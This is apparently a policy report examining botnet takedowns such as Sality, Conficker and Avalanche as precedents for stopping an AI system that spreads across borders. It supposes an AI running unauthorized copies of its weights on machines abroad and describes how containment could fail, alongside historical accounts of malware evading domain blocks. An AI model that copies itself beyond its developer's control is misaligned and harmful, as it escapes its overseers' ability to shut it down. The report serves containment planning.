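# Multinational botnet takedowns as a precedent for containing an AI system that spreads across borders

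## What a botnet takedown is, and why it is compared with stopping a spreading AI system

A botnet is a network of infected computers directed by one controller, usually without the owners' knowledge. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords and flood websites with so much traffic that they stop working. States have used them too. *Zero Botnets* (Healey and Knake, 2018) describes Chinese, Russian and Iranian attacks of this kind on targets abroad, including the New York Times and American banks. A takedown cuts the controller off from the infected computers. Since the controller, the infected computers and the equipment between them are often in different countries, a takedown may need people in all of those countries to act, preferably at the same time.

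A recent example is Sality, a botnet that had run since 2003. At its peak it had as many as one million infected machines, according to *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (The Brussels Times, 2026). On 31 August 2026, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania cut off its operator, with support from the EU police agency Europol, the security company CrowdStrike and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infected machines. Europol had been helping to find and remove parts of the network since 2017.

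Operations like this one are a possible precedent for a newer problem, stopping a spreading AI system. Such a system runs copies of itself, without authorization, on computers its developer does not control. If some of those computers were abroad, a government trying to stop it would face much the same difficulty as the police who went after Sality. How far the precedent applies depends on what a takedown involves, which is easiest to see by following a single infected computer.

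### One computer, from infection to its first order

A computer can be infected by a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without any action by a user. The Morris worm of 1988 infected an estimated 6,000 systems, according to IEEE's *Computer worms*. Other malware depends on a mistake by the user. SocGholish, for instance, reached its victims as a fake browser update on hacked websites.

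At this stage the maker of the vulnerable software can fix the flaw, and the laptop's owner can install the update. If the infection comes from a hacked website, the site's operator, who may live on another continent, can clean it. During an action against SocGholish in mid-2026, the authorities cleaned 14,971 websites themselves, including some run by restaurants and vehicle repair shops, as The Brussels Times reported in *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks* (2026).

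The malware on the laptop now fetches instructions from a control server, a computer that supplies infected machines with orders or new code. If the operator wrote that server's numerical address into the malware, the whole botnet would be lost when the server went offline. Most botnets therefore use a domain name, which the operator can point at a new machine whenever the old one fails. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) attributes much of the difficulty of takedowns to this ability to switch servers.

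A registrar sells domain names to customers, and a registry keeps the master database of all the names under one ending, such as .org. When the laptop looks up the operator's domain name, the registry's records direct the query to a name server, which returns the address of the control server. Either the registrar or the registry can make this lookup fail by putting the name on hold.

They can also change the records so that the name leads somewhere else, typically to a sinkhole, which is a server run by defenders that sends infected machines no orders and allows them to be counted. This takes only a small change. *Cracking the Wall of Confinement* (Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the records of one malicious domain before and after the FBI took it over, and the main difference is that the FBI's name servers have replaced the registrar's. When defenders sinkholed the Beebone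 botnet, they counted more than 35,000 infected machines, nearly three times the original estimate, according to eWeek's *Joint International Effort Disrupts Beebone Botnet*.

It matters a good deal whether a registrar or the registry acts. eWeek's *Virut Botnet Crippled in Multinational Takedown Effort* describes how Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and botnets, persuaded several Polish registrars to suspend the domain names that the Virut botnet used. The gang quickly moved them to another registrar. The botnet suffered serious damage only when NASK, the registry for Poland's .pl domain, began to act against it.

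NASK is a country-code registry, which means it manages the domain ending of a country or territory. Such registries answer to national authority, as the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) explains, whereas generic endings like .org come under rules set through ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN's contracts have included new duties to act against abuse since April 2024, but they do not make a registry answerable to every police force in the world. In ICANN's *Framework for Registry Operator to Respond to Security Threats*, a voluntary document for generic registries, the clearest case for priority is a report from the police of the registry's own country or an order from a court with jurisdiction over it. A foreign police force with neither has a weaker claim to priority. The framework also lists "take no action" among the registry's options.

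Some malware uses a domain generation algorithm, code that generates a new list of domain names each day for infected machines to check for instructions. Defenders then have to block new names every day across many top-level domains, such as .com and .org.

The control server itself usually sits in a hosting firm's data centre, and the firm can switch it off. TechRadar's *17 million strong botnet of compromised devices dismantled by Dutch authorities* describes a hosting provider doing this after the Dutch authorities acted against 200 servers. Some hosting firms, however, make a business of ignoring complaints. In 2016 an American company under attack from the Mirai botnet traced the control server to a host in Ukraine, which did not answer. Healey and Knake report that the company's vice president then wrote to four of the internet providers that carried the host's traffic, but none helped.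 A fifth, the Finnish firm TeliaSonera, cut the server's connection over its network, and the attack shrank to a size the American company could manage.

The last party is the laptop's own internet provider. When an infected machine connects to a sinkhole, defenders learn the machine's network address, but often only the provider can match that address to a customer. American law forbids providers to hand over the customer's name without a subpoena, and European privacy law treats the address as personal data. Many providers are also reluctant to warn their customers because of the cost. Finnish providers, however, voluntarily notify the owners of infected machines and quarantine the machines if necessary. Healey and Knake note that Finland consistently has one of the lowest infection rates in the developed world.

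### Three aims that do not bring each other about

A takedown can cut off the controller, remove the malware or lead to the arrest of the operators. Press releases tend not to distinguish between these outcomes, but the distinction matters for the rest of this report.

Cutting off the controller is the easiest step for defenders to take from a distance, because it requires changes to domain names and servers but not to the infected computers. It is also often feasible. Nadji and colleagues examined 45 botnets active in 2013 and judged that action against domain names alone would probably disable 42 of them.

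The malware stays on the infected machines, however, until someone removes it. Machines still infected with Sality now contact computers that CrowdStrike controls, and Shadowserver passes what CrowdStrike learns to internet providers and national agencies, according to TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet*. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of police action against firms that sell website-flooding attacks, mentions that many of the home and office routers in the VPNFilter botnet were still compromised two years after it was disrupted.

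A machine that is still infected after a takedown remains a risk because defenders have to keep it cut off from the criminals who controlled it. Alowaisheq and colleagues found that more than 14% of the domains taken down over a ten-month period had already gone back on the market, and that criminals had bought some of them again. The coalition that fought the Conficker worm even let three of its own sinkhole domains expire in 2011, and the buyers gained access to more than 30,000 domains that the coalition had taken from criminals.

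Remediation means removing the malware from infected computers, as distinct from cutting off its controller. Owners can do it one machine at a time. Defenders who take over a control server can sometimes do it in bulk. In April 2011, the FBI seized the Coreflood botnet's servers and replaced them with its own, which sent instructions to disable the malware, as eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* describes. This is more intrusive than redirecting a domain name, because the police are changing something on computers that belong to people who have committed no crime, some of whom may live under another country's law. A cleaned machine also won't stay clean if its software flaw remains open and the operator is still at large. Kepner, Bernays and colleagues (2022), in another paper called *Zero Botnets*, treat fixing infected machines and seizing control domains as separate steps in a process that takes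 months to years.

Arrests target the people who would otherwise rebuild a botnet. While defenders were trying to seize the Mariposa botnet's domain names, its operators bribed a registrar to give them back. Spamhaus expects the arrest of the alleged developer of VenomRAT, a remote-control program, to bring a lasting decline in its control servers, and contrasts this with Latrodectus, malware that reappeared in the second half of 2025 after police had acted against it. The mid-2026 operation mentioned above, in which the authorities and their partners targeted 326 servers and 142 domains, was partly aimed at StealC, a password-stealing program. Otto (2026) reported in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* that Europol and nine countries were acting against StealC again by November. The first operation had therefore not eliminated StealC,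 though the second may have hit other customers' servers rather than rebuilt ones, because criminals sell and rent this kind of malware to one another.

An arrest alone does not clean the infected computers. In Sality's case, an arrest might not even have slowed the spread, because CrowdStrike found that the botnet kept renewing its infections without any effort by the operator.

Healey and Knake counted 23 partial or total botnet takedowns in ten years, and concluded in 2018 that the FBI's successes had not measurably reduced the number of botnets or infected devices. Individual takedowns have been much more successful against their targets. They are the more relevant comparison for AI, because a government facing a spreading AI system would want to stop that system rather than eliminate all such systems.

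### What asking for help involves

Nearly every step above may require a request to someone abroad. The formal channel is mutual legal assistance, a slow procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence or seize property for a criminal case. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Improving the Workflow of Fighting Botnets* (2022) explains that an operation involving registries in several countries may need several such requests. Where no treaty exists, many registries will act only after a local court adopts the foreign order. No central body confirms that a botnet is real, so the police have to demonstrate the threat to each foreign party.

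The permission required depends on the action. A registry can reserve a botnet's unregistered domain names without a court order, which prevents anyone from buying them. To sinkhole the names, the registry must create them and point them at a third party, and registries often insist on a court order for that. Registries for generic top-level domains also need ICANN's permission to register names themselves. They apply confidentially because each application must describe the coming operation.

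The organisers of a takedown need help from many parties in many places, but they also need secrecy. If the botnet's operator hears that defenders have worked out the list of future domain names, the operator can change the algorithm and the work is lost. The organisers therefore want to tell as few people as possible, and only what those people need to know. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network describes this conflict but does not claim to resolve it. In practice, every request for help reveals part of the secret, and the organisers choose what to reveal, to whom and when.

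### The comparison with AI

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. A spreading AI system would therefore need machines powerful enough to run it, network connections between them, and probably domain names and accounts with hosting firms. Each of these has an owner and falls under some country's law. The developer's home government could order its own companies to shut off what they control, but, like the FBI, it could not order a hosting firm in Ukraine or a registry in Poland to do so.

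If a frontier state, one where companies develop the most capable AI models, could not stop a spreading AI system alone, it would have to ask other states, or companies in them, for help. Asking would reveal at least part of the event, so the state might have a reason to reveal it early, while action could still limit it.

This argument by analogy has an obvious weak point. Ordinary botnet malware depends on commands from its controller, so cutting off the controller makes it largely harmless, but an AI system that carries its own weights might operate without commands. Sality is a closer match than most botnets in one respect, because its infected machines passed instructions to one another without a central control server, but it still had a human operator whose channel the defenders could close.

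The botnet cases can provide evidence about how people behave when they need foreign help against code that is already running. The technical details of each takedown matter less here than who had to cooperate, what the organisers told them and when, and who refused. Press accounts of the Sality takedown name the countries and private partners and mention weekly calls in the weeks before the action, but they leave out what the registries learned in advance and whether any company declined to help. Refusals are probably under-reported in general, because most public accounts of takedowns describe operations that went ahead.

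## Conficker, 2008–2010: registries in more than 100 countries block a worm's domains

Conficker was a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008 and infected millions of them, in nearly every country. The people who fought it were mostly volunteers from software companies, universities and the domain name industry. No government directed them, and unlike the police who acted against Avalanche in 2016, they had no court order covering the whole operation. They asked registries around the world to block the domain names that infected machines contacted for instructions, and most of the registries agreed.

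The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a "lessons learned" report that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. It is based largely on interviews with 15 members of the working group, who also reviewed the draft, so its judgements of the working group's success are mostly the members' own.

### The patch and the first two variants

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw that allowed an attacker to run code on a Windows computer remotely, without a password. The company usually releases patches on the second Tuesday of the month, but it released this one early because code that exploited the flaw was already circulating. It also warned that the flaw could be used to build a worm. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

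The worm arrived four weeks after the patch. SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, runs sensors that detect worms scanning for computers to infect. For most of 20 November, they detected about 3,000 infected computers an hour, little more than usual. By nine the next morning, the figure was 115,000. A second variant, B, appeared on 29 December. It could also spread on USB sticks, which carried it into networks the first had not reached. The worm infected computers in the British, French and German armed forces.

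Neither variant did much visible damage. Both waited for further code, which they looked for using a domain generation algorithm. Each day the malware put the date into a formula and computed 250 meaningless domain names. All machines running the same variant used the same formula and date, so they produced the same list. Variant A used five generic endings (.com, .net, .org, .info and .biz), and variant B added three country-code endings (.cn for China, .ws for Samoa and .cc for the Cocos Islands). Machines running variant A tried the names on their list every three hours, and those running variant B every two (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, *Conficker C Analysis*, SRI, 2009).

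Almost none of these names were registered. The worm's author or authors could compute the same list in advance and only needed to register one name and point it to a control server. Infected machines would find the server within hours, download a file from it, and run the file only if it had a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

Defenders can use the same predictability to register the names first. They extract the formula from a captured copy of the worm, which several researchers did with Conficker without much trouble, and run it with future dates. They then register every name it produces and point it at a sinkhole, or ask the registry to make the name unavailable. The method leaves little room for mistakes, because the worm's author needs only one name that the defenders missed. Without the secret key, Conficker's defenders could count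 the infected machines but could not send the worm a command to delete itself, which police were able to do with Emotet in 2021.

### Who would pay for the names

The security company FireEye had tried pre-registration only weeks earlier against Srizbi, one of the largest spam botnets of the time. Srizbi had lost its control servers when a hosting facility called McColo went offline. FireEye, with Microsoft, the registry operator VeriSign and others, registered the domain names that the operators could have used to regain control of the infected machines. This worked for about two weeks, until FireEye ran short of money to keep buying names and the operators took the botnet back.

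In the first effort against Conficker, a small company called Support Intelligence registered 500 of the worm's domain names a day at its own expense. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that the company asked ICANN for help with the cost on 28 January 2009. Piscitello was a security technologist at ICANN, and his chronology is the main record from ICANN's side. Symantec, Kaspersky and the registrar eNom contributed some funds, but Neustar, which ran .biz, concluded that the arrangement could not last and depended too much on one person.

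Rodney Joffe of Neustar asked ICANN to waive the fee it charges on each registration, arguing that the worm threatened the domain name system. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed and later extended the waiver to all names connected with Conficker. Most participating registrars also charged nothing.

ICANN happened to have a conference on domain name system security scheduled in Atlanta for 3 and 4 February. Microsoft, the FBI, several researchers and ICANN's senior management met there with VeriSign, Afilias and Neustar, which together ran all five domain endings used by variant A. The registries' involvement meant the defenders could stop buying names one by one. Researchers would compute the daily lists and send them to the registries, which would block the names. On 12 February the group went public, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's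 arrest. By that day the group had secured every name on the lists for the next ten days, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2*.

ICANN later turned its improvised waiver into a standing procedure, the Expedited Registry Security Request. A generic registry facing a present or imminent threat can use this confidential application, described in the previous section, to ask ICANN to excuse it from a specific term of its contract for as long as the response takes. The procedure covers only generic registries, which had cooperated within days. It doesn't help with country-code registries, whose objections came from national law rather than ICANN's contracts.

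### China agrees to block, but not to share

Variant B used .cn domains, so the group needed help from CNNIC, the .cn registry. CNNIC has close ties to the Chinese government, and members expected difficulty. They worked hard on the request, and ICANN staff helped the researchers reach CNNIC, which agreed quickly once a local holiday was over. The group publicly thanked CNNIC and other contributors on 12 February.

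China could then act more thoroughly than most countries. Some analysts told the Rendon Group that the Chinese authorities had even taken over domains that were already registered, without first checking who owned them. In most countries, a registry that did this would have faced serious protest.

China directed its share of the names to its own sinkhole, and attempts to exchange sinkhole data between China and the United States later became a point of conflict within the group. The Rendon Group does not explain what either side asked for or refused. Sharing this data was a different kind of request from blocking names. To block a name, CNNIC had only to change its own records, and China's own infected computers benefited. Sinkhole data lists the addresses of a country's infected machines, which would be useful to anyone planning an attack. Members worried that criminals would misuse it this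 way, so the group had placed its own central store of data at Georgia Tech, a university that the competing companies regarded as neutral.

### Variant C: 50,000 names a day

The worm's author was following these efforts. On 16 February, four days after the announcement, a modified version of variant B appeared that could receive new code without looking up a domain name. Porras and colleagues estimate that a largely rewritten variant began spreading on 4 March to machines that already had B. Most researchers call it C, but Microsoft calls it D.

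From 1 April, a date written into its code, variant C would generate 50,000 domain names a day instead of 250. It also dropped the generic endings and used country-code endings from all over the world. The Rendon Group gives the number of these endings as 110 in some places and 116 in others. The figures differ because six endings occur twice among the 116 suffixes in the code that Porras and colleagues published, once alone and once with a prefix, as in .tw and .com.tw. The names therefore fell under 110 registries, nearly all of which had not been involved before.

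SRI's researchers published their analysis on 8 March, so the defenders had a little over three weeks. Several of them later said the effort would have been useless if extracting the formula had taken six months.

### What one missed name was worth

Each machine running variant C chose 500 of the day's 50,000 names at random and looked up each of them once, so it had a 1% chance of choosing any particular name. If the defenders missed one name and the worm's author registered it, about 1% of the infected machines would find it that day. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) made this calculation five days before the deadline (Downadup is another name for Conficker).

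The share of machines that the worm's author can reach in a day rises quickly as more names are left open. Each machine has a 0.99 probability of not choosing a given name, so if *k* names are open, the probability that it chooses none of them is about 0.99^*k*. The author can therefore reach about 1 − 0.99^*k* of the machines in a day.

| Names left open on one day | Share of the day's list | Machines reached that day |
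|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | about 10% |
| 100 | 0.2% | about 63% |
| 431 | 0.9% | about 99% |

Blocking 99.8% of the names would thus still have let the worm's author reach almost two thirds of the machines. The last row shows the effect of a single registry refusing to take part. Divided evenly among 116 suffixes, 50,000 names come to about 431 each, so one refusal would have left enough names open to reach practically every machine in a day. The author would have had to register all 431 to do that, but could have used far fewer over a longer period. One new name each day would have reached about 26% of the machines after 30 days by the same formula, and Symantec put the figure at a third.

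These figures assume ideal conditions. Some machines are switched off on a given day, and the defenders may notice a hostile name and close it within hours. Symantec pointed out an error in the other direction. Machines running variant C could pass new code to one another directly, so the first 1% might have been enough to supply many of the rest.

The working group's actual mistakes came before 1 April and involved the older lists, where the 1% does not apply. Machines running A or B tried all 250 of their names several times a day, so every online machine with variant B would try to contact a name missed on B's list. The Rendon Group says in one place that the working group failed to register two names, on 10 and 17 March, and in another that it failed to register three. The first machines changed to variant C around 5 March, and Porras and colleagues believed that they also received the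 new code through a domain name. If so, that name may be the third, but the Rendon Group does not say.

Nearly a million machines moved to variant C through these gaps, out of about three million that Symantec estimated were running variant B at the time. It is not clear why the rest did not move. A single server may have been unable to handle so many requests at once, which Symantec suggested as a possible reason that variant C made fewer requests.

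If the lists for A and B came to 500 names a day, the group missed only two or three of the about 17,000 names it had to secure between its announcement and 17 March. The Rendon Group attributes the mistakes mainly to human error among volunteers, many of whom had full-time jobs and little time to double-check the lists. On 19 March one member wrote to the others that they had lost the battle. Others thought, both then and a year later, that holding the remaining machines infected with A or B mattered more than anything variant C might do.

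### Three weeks to reach 110 registries

ICANN had never before tried to coordinate an emergency with all the country-code registries, and its staff had to improvise. They found that some of the official contact details were wrong, or led to people without the authority to act. They enlisted the regional associations of registries to spread the word. They could reach some registries through companies already in the group, such as Afilias, which handled the technical side of about a dozen country-code endings, including those of India, Honduras and Belize.

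Each registry received a list of only the names under its own ending, with a briefing that members called the "go pack", which covered the threat, why everyone had to act together and what the registry would have to do. Variant C's names were only four to ten characters long, so some were bound to be registered already. The registry had to find these and decide whether their owners were genuine. Even the older, shorter lists had included a domain owned by Southwest Airlines. Millions of infected machines were due to contact it on 13 March, and the airline had to redirect it to one of the group's sinkholes to avoid being overwhelmed.

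Most registries agreed. Some first wanted to check their domestic regulations, and a few concluded that registering the names as requested would violate those rules. Some said they needed a court order to block a name that already had an owner. This was close to a refusal, because the worm produced a new list of names every day, and Piscitello notes that even one day's delay at a court could hold up the response. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it, which the Rendon Group attributes to a misunderstanding, perhaps a linguistic one.

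The sources disagree about how complete the cooperation was. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) claims that ICANN had secured all 110 endings by 1 April. The Rendon Group agrees that the defenders blocked all the names that day, but also reports that some registries cited domestic law. Piscitello writes that some operators would not block names without a court order, and that ICANN's staff doubted from the start that every registry would take part in time. His account is the most convincing because he worked for ICANN, which had the most reason to claim complete success. Ziegast (2011), in *conficker.[ccTLD]*, a set of slides for a meeting of domain name operators, recorded "some success" against variant C. Ziegast, who worked for the Internet Systems Consortium, one of the group's members, added that anything short of 100% amounted to failure, and the arithmetic above supports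 him.

### What the group told outsiders

By late March the group's mailing list had at least 300 members, and some of them suspected that the worm's author was among them. The organisers split the group into smaller lists for tasks such as analysing the malware and registering domain names, and about a dozen people made the main decisions. In February a member had persuaded a journalist not to write about the group before its announcement. Later the group asked for part of a technical paper on the worm to be removed before publication.

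Secrecy had limits, however, because the defenders could not choose which registries and internet providers the worm would involve. One member told the Rendon Group, "At some point you have to give information to those you don't trust." Greater secrecy might not have helped anyway, because the worm's author could find out that a name was taken by trying to register it. The tailored lists were a sensible compromise, since they told each registry what it had to block and little else.

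Relations with the US government were unexpectedly poor. FBI staff attended the Atlanta meeting, and individual researchers kept in touch with contacts at the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. But US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, joined the mailing list only in mid-March, two months after the worm had become front-page news. Most members who discussed the matter said they gave the government information and got none back. Some discovered that officials had copied their research word for word into classified briefings without naming them. One interviewee described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". This was a little unfair, because the government funded SRI's research, without which nobody would have had the domain lists so soon.

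Law enforcement agencies from several other countries also had representatives on the lists but, as institutions, contributed nothing. Several members did not regret the lack of government help, because they thought a leading role for Washington would have turned a technical request into a political one and made help from abroad harder to get. This case doesn't show whether they were right. China agreed to a request from ICANN and a group of companies, but nobody knows whether it would have agreed to the same request from the American government.

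### 1 April and the update that avoided the blocks

The date attracted wide publicity, including a segment on *60 Minutes*. The working group had told journalists that 1 April would begin a new stage for the worm, but that they should not expect a major event that day. The Rendon Group adds that the worm's author was very unlikely to attack on the first day, when the security community was watching closely. On the day, the infected machines looked up their domain names, found no instructions and carried on as before.

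A week later, the author updated the machines running variant C anyway. They received the new code, known as variant E, from one another. Porras and colleagues had described the mechanism in March. Each machine listens on network ports that can be calculated from its internet address, so another infected machine can try addresses at random, work out which ports to use, and connect. If either has a file signed by the author, it passes the file on. Registries cannot interfere because the process uses no domain names, which makes this the part of the story most directly relevant to a spreading AI system. Some of the defenders came to believe that the 50,000 names had been a diversion, meant to exhaust them while the author prepared the other channel.

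Conficker was a sophisticated worm put to petty use. Variant E installed a program for sending spam and a fake antivirus product designed to frighten people into paying for it. On 3 May it deleted itself and left variant C in place. The worm's author had most likely rented the machines to another criminal group for a month. No new variants followed and, as far as the Rendon Group could tell, the machines received no further orders. A year after the deadline, Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure called Conficker a "headless botnet" (Prince, 2010, *Conficker*).

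The group regarded keeping the worm's author from controlling infected machines as its main achievement, and nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed called it a success. This seems fair for machines running variants A and B, because they received nothing more after the mistakes of March and most had no other way to get commands. The claim is much weaker for variant C, since the author did control those machines in April and presumably could have done so again.

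It is also uncertain how hard the worm's author was trying. If even one country-code registry did not take part on 1 April, as Piscitello's account implies, hundreds of names were available for anyone to register, and there is no sign that the author registered any. Several interviewees conceded that a determined opponent would eventually have found a gap. Some thought the publicity had frightened the author off. Others suspected that Conficker had been a test of the defenders, or a distraction from other malware that was making money. A few believed a state was behind it, though there was little public evidence for that. The $250,000 reward led to no arrest, and nobody had publicly identified the author when the Rendon Group completed its report in June 2010.

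### Keeping the blocks in place

The defenders had no plan for stopping. If they stopped blocking the domains, the worm's author could regain control of millions of machines, so they had to keep sending lists to the registries month after month. Nearly all the country-code registries agreed to continue until the end of 2009, with varying enthusiasm. By the time of the Rendon Group's report, some had said that they would no longer block variant C's domains. ICANN had waived its fees, but the registries still had to pay staff to process the lists and investigate collisions, and some remained uneasy about their legal position. In 2011 Ziegast described the work as a "mostly unfunded mandate". That year, the coalition let three of its own sinkhole domains expire.

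All the registries needed to block Conficker A and B stayed. There were far fewer of them, and most were companies that had belonged to the group from the beginning.

Interviewees also described exhaustion from the effort, and the most common advice they would have given themselves a year earlier was to prepare for a long campaign. Asked whether the same community could have handled two such worms at once, one said it would have found a way and another said there was no chance. A third thought this had already happened, and that Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, had grown so large because everybody was busy with Conficker.

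### The machines that nobody cleaned

The group acknowledged that it had failed to get infected computers cleaned up. Microsoft had released a removal tool in January 2009, but the people who most needed it did not update their computers. Later variants of the worm also switched off Windows updates and blocked access to security companies' websites. Many infected machines ran pirated copies of Windows, whose owners were less likely to install patches. The group could see the machines' addresses in its sinkholes, but it had no authority over their owners and no organised way of reaching the internet providers.

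In late October 2009, almost a year after the worm appeared, about seven million systems were still infected, according to Shadowserver Foundation figures cited by Piscitello. The Rendon Group gives a range of five to thirteen million for variants A and B alone. Variant C, the focus of the March effort, was visible at more than a million internet addresses in April and at between 300,000 and 400,000 by December.

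Several governments later set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Conficker offered a good test of these centres because its sinkholes kept counting infected machines for years, while the worm's author did nothing to replace those that were lost. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used six years of these counts and found that nearly a million machines were still infected. It found no evidence that the leading national programmes had made any difference, according to The Register (2015), which named those of Australia, Germany and Ireland. Much of the variation in infection levels between countries followed general conditions such as the use of unlicensed software.

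Other counts from about the same time are similar. DomainTools reported more than 700,000 infected internet addresses contacting the sinkholes nearly seven years after the worm appeared, and Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* cites a working group estimate of more than 600,000. Neither figure is exact, because an address may represent several machines or none still in use. The most recent available numbers are from the security company Trend Micro, whose products detected Conficker about 300,000 times in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker*. Those are detections, not infected machines, but there were still well over 20,000 a month eight years after Microsoft released the patch.

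## Avalanche, 2016: police in some 30 countries act on one day

On 30 November 2016, police, prosecutors and domain registries in dozens of countries acted together to shut down Avalanche, a hosting service for criminals. Like the volunteers who fought Conficker, they blocked domain names before infected machines could look them up. But they also had court orders, seized servers and made arrests, and they planned all of this for a single day. The investigation had taken more than four years, and they kept blocking names for years afterwards.

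### What Avalanche sold

Avalanche started as a phishing operation that lured people to fake bank websites. It was responsible for two thirds of all phishing attacks in the second half of 2009, according to *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020). When banks made this fraud harder to commit on their websites, the operators turned to malware, and then to renting out their network to other criminals. More than 20 kinds of malware came to depend on it, including GozNym, which stole banking passwords, and Nymaim, which encrypted victims' files for ransom.

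*Behind the Botnet* (Miedema, 2022), a master's thesis based on servers, network traffic and databases that German police collected, gives the most detailed description of the business. It counts 59 customers, who stayed for about five and a half months on average. They paid $25 or $35 to register a domain name and $100 to $150 for a server. Payment records from June 2015 to April 2016 suggest revenue of about $7,500 a month, far less than the hundreds of millions of euros in losses that the police linked to the network.

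Avalanche's customers paid mainly to hide their control servers, which sat behind two layers of other machines. The outer layer was made up of hacked servers with weak passwords, and behind it were servers that Avalanche rented, nearly all from different hosting firms. An infected computer communicated only with the outer layer, so a researcher who followed its traffic would reach a hacked machine and get no further.

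### Double fast flux

Avalanche used a technique called fast flux, in which a domain name leads to a frequently changing set of addresses. Each address belongs to a hacked machine that passes traffic along. If the addresses had stayed the same, defenders could have blocked them one by one.

The weak point of ordinary fast flux is the name server that gives out these addresses. If it keeps the same address, defenders can get its hosting firm to switch it off, and the domain stops working. Double fast flux changes the name server's address as well.

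Miedema reconstructs what happened when an infected computer looked up one of these names. The query went to the name server, which was a hacked machine. That machine most likely forwarded the query to a rented server in the second layer, which selected one of several addresses from Avalanche's database. The infected computer then connected to the machine at that address, which was also hacked and relayed its traffic inwards. A later lookup of the same name could go through a different name server and lead to a different address.

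The domain name did not change, so a registry could still block it. But the malware also used domain generation algorithms, so defenders faced the same problem as with Conficker, this time for some 20 kinds of malware at once.

Seizing individual servers achieved little against this arrangement. The operators regularly sent test requests through their machines to see which ones still worked, and they checked Spamhaus's public blocklists for their own domains. The operators could therefore replace a lost machine quickly. Even the loss of the central control server might have been temporary, because another computer connected to it every two hours, probably to make a backup. The test requests also created a weakness, since anyone who tapped one server could follow them to others. Miedema does not say whether the police used this.

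### Why the investigation took four years

The case began in 2012, when ransomware locked a large number of computers in Germany. Prosecutors in Verden and police in Lüneburg, both in Lower Saxony, investigated. They traced the e-mails that carried the ransomware to a set of servers, which the criminals replaced every week or two. To monitor a server, the investigators needed a warrant, often from another country, and getting a foreign warrant could easily take longer than the criminals kept the server. The lead prosecutor, Frank Lange, complained in an interview that Americans just laughed when they got mail from a German judge. Even when the investigators gained access to a server, it was often encrypted.

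Cooperation with the Americans improved in June 2015, when the German team joined forces with the FBI, which had opened its own investigation on behalf of American victims. By combining their evidence, they identified 16 suspects and two administrators. Meanwhile, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the Fraunhofer Institute, a research organisation, analysed more than 130 terabytes of captured data to work out how the servers were connected, according to iTnews' *EU, US cops kill Avalanche global crime botnet*.

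The organisers had planned to act in 2015. They postponed the operation to late 2016 so that they could identify the people behind the network, according to Eurojust's *Operation Avalanche* (2017). The delay allowed more harm, because Avalanche's users were sending more than a million malicious e-mails a week. Waiting was still defensible, since operators who remained free could have built a new network. A government facing a spreading AI system might not be able to wait a year.

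### Asking other states to act

In 2015 the German authorities approached Europol and Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors in different countries work together. Each request for mutual legal assistance was a letter to the other state's authorities. Eurojust worked out what each country's law required, helped draft the letters and tried to ensure that the recipients acted on them in time. One of its experts supplied contacts in countries outside the agency's usual network. IberRed, an association for legal cooperation, provided a link to Spanish-speaking countries, mainly in South America.

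Some authorities worried about sovereignty because the servers to be shut down were in many jurisdictions. Eurojust reports that discussions resolved this concern but does not explain how. Presumably each country acted against the servers on its own territory.

The other problem was "unborn" domains, the lawyers' term for names that nobody had registered yet. In several participating countries, the authorities could not lawfully seize a domain that did not exist. A prosecutor under such a law has to wait until a criminal registers the name. Eurojust's expert assured the authorities that the domains would be registered by the time of the action.

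Lange later said the operation had depended on quick cooperation "beyond the traditional means of legal assistance". He also thanked Eurojust for getting letters to the right recipients. The formal requests seem to have given each country the authority to act, while meetings and personal contacts allowed them all to act on the same date.

The Fraunhofer Institute computed every domain name that the malware might use during the following year. Shadowserver's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018) puts the total at about 832,000 names under 60 endings, in 57 jurisdictions. Shadowserver had set up a non-profit registrar, the Registrar of Last Resort, in 2014 to help with malicious domains, and the two organisations approached the registries together. A US federal court in Pennsylvania issued a restraining order against the names. Where no court order was available, the organisers asked the registry to help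 voluntarily.

Shadowserver says the Avalanche team eventually found a way to deal with every domain ending, which Conficker's defenders had probably not managed. Shadowserver is describing an operation it took part in, but the team did have advantages over Conficker's defenders, including more time, fewer endings and the backing of prosecutors.

### The action day

Europol hosted a command post in The Hague, where the German prosecutor and police worked with representatives of other countries and private companies. The final stage took three days, and the partners announced the result on 1 December.

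INTERPOL's *'Avalanche' network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016) reports that police arrested five people, searched 37 premises and seized 39 servers. Hosting firms took another 221 servers offline after receiving abuse notifications. More than 800,000 domains, under over 60 top-level domains, were blocked, seized or sinkholed. The network's malware had victims in more than 180 countries.

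About 85% of the 260 servers therefore went offline without being seized, because hosting firms responded to notices. Hosting firms can ignore such notices, as happened in the Mirai case, but this action also removed the domain names and the other servers, so the operators had much less to rebuild with.

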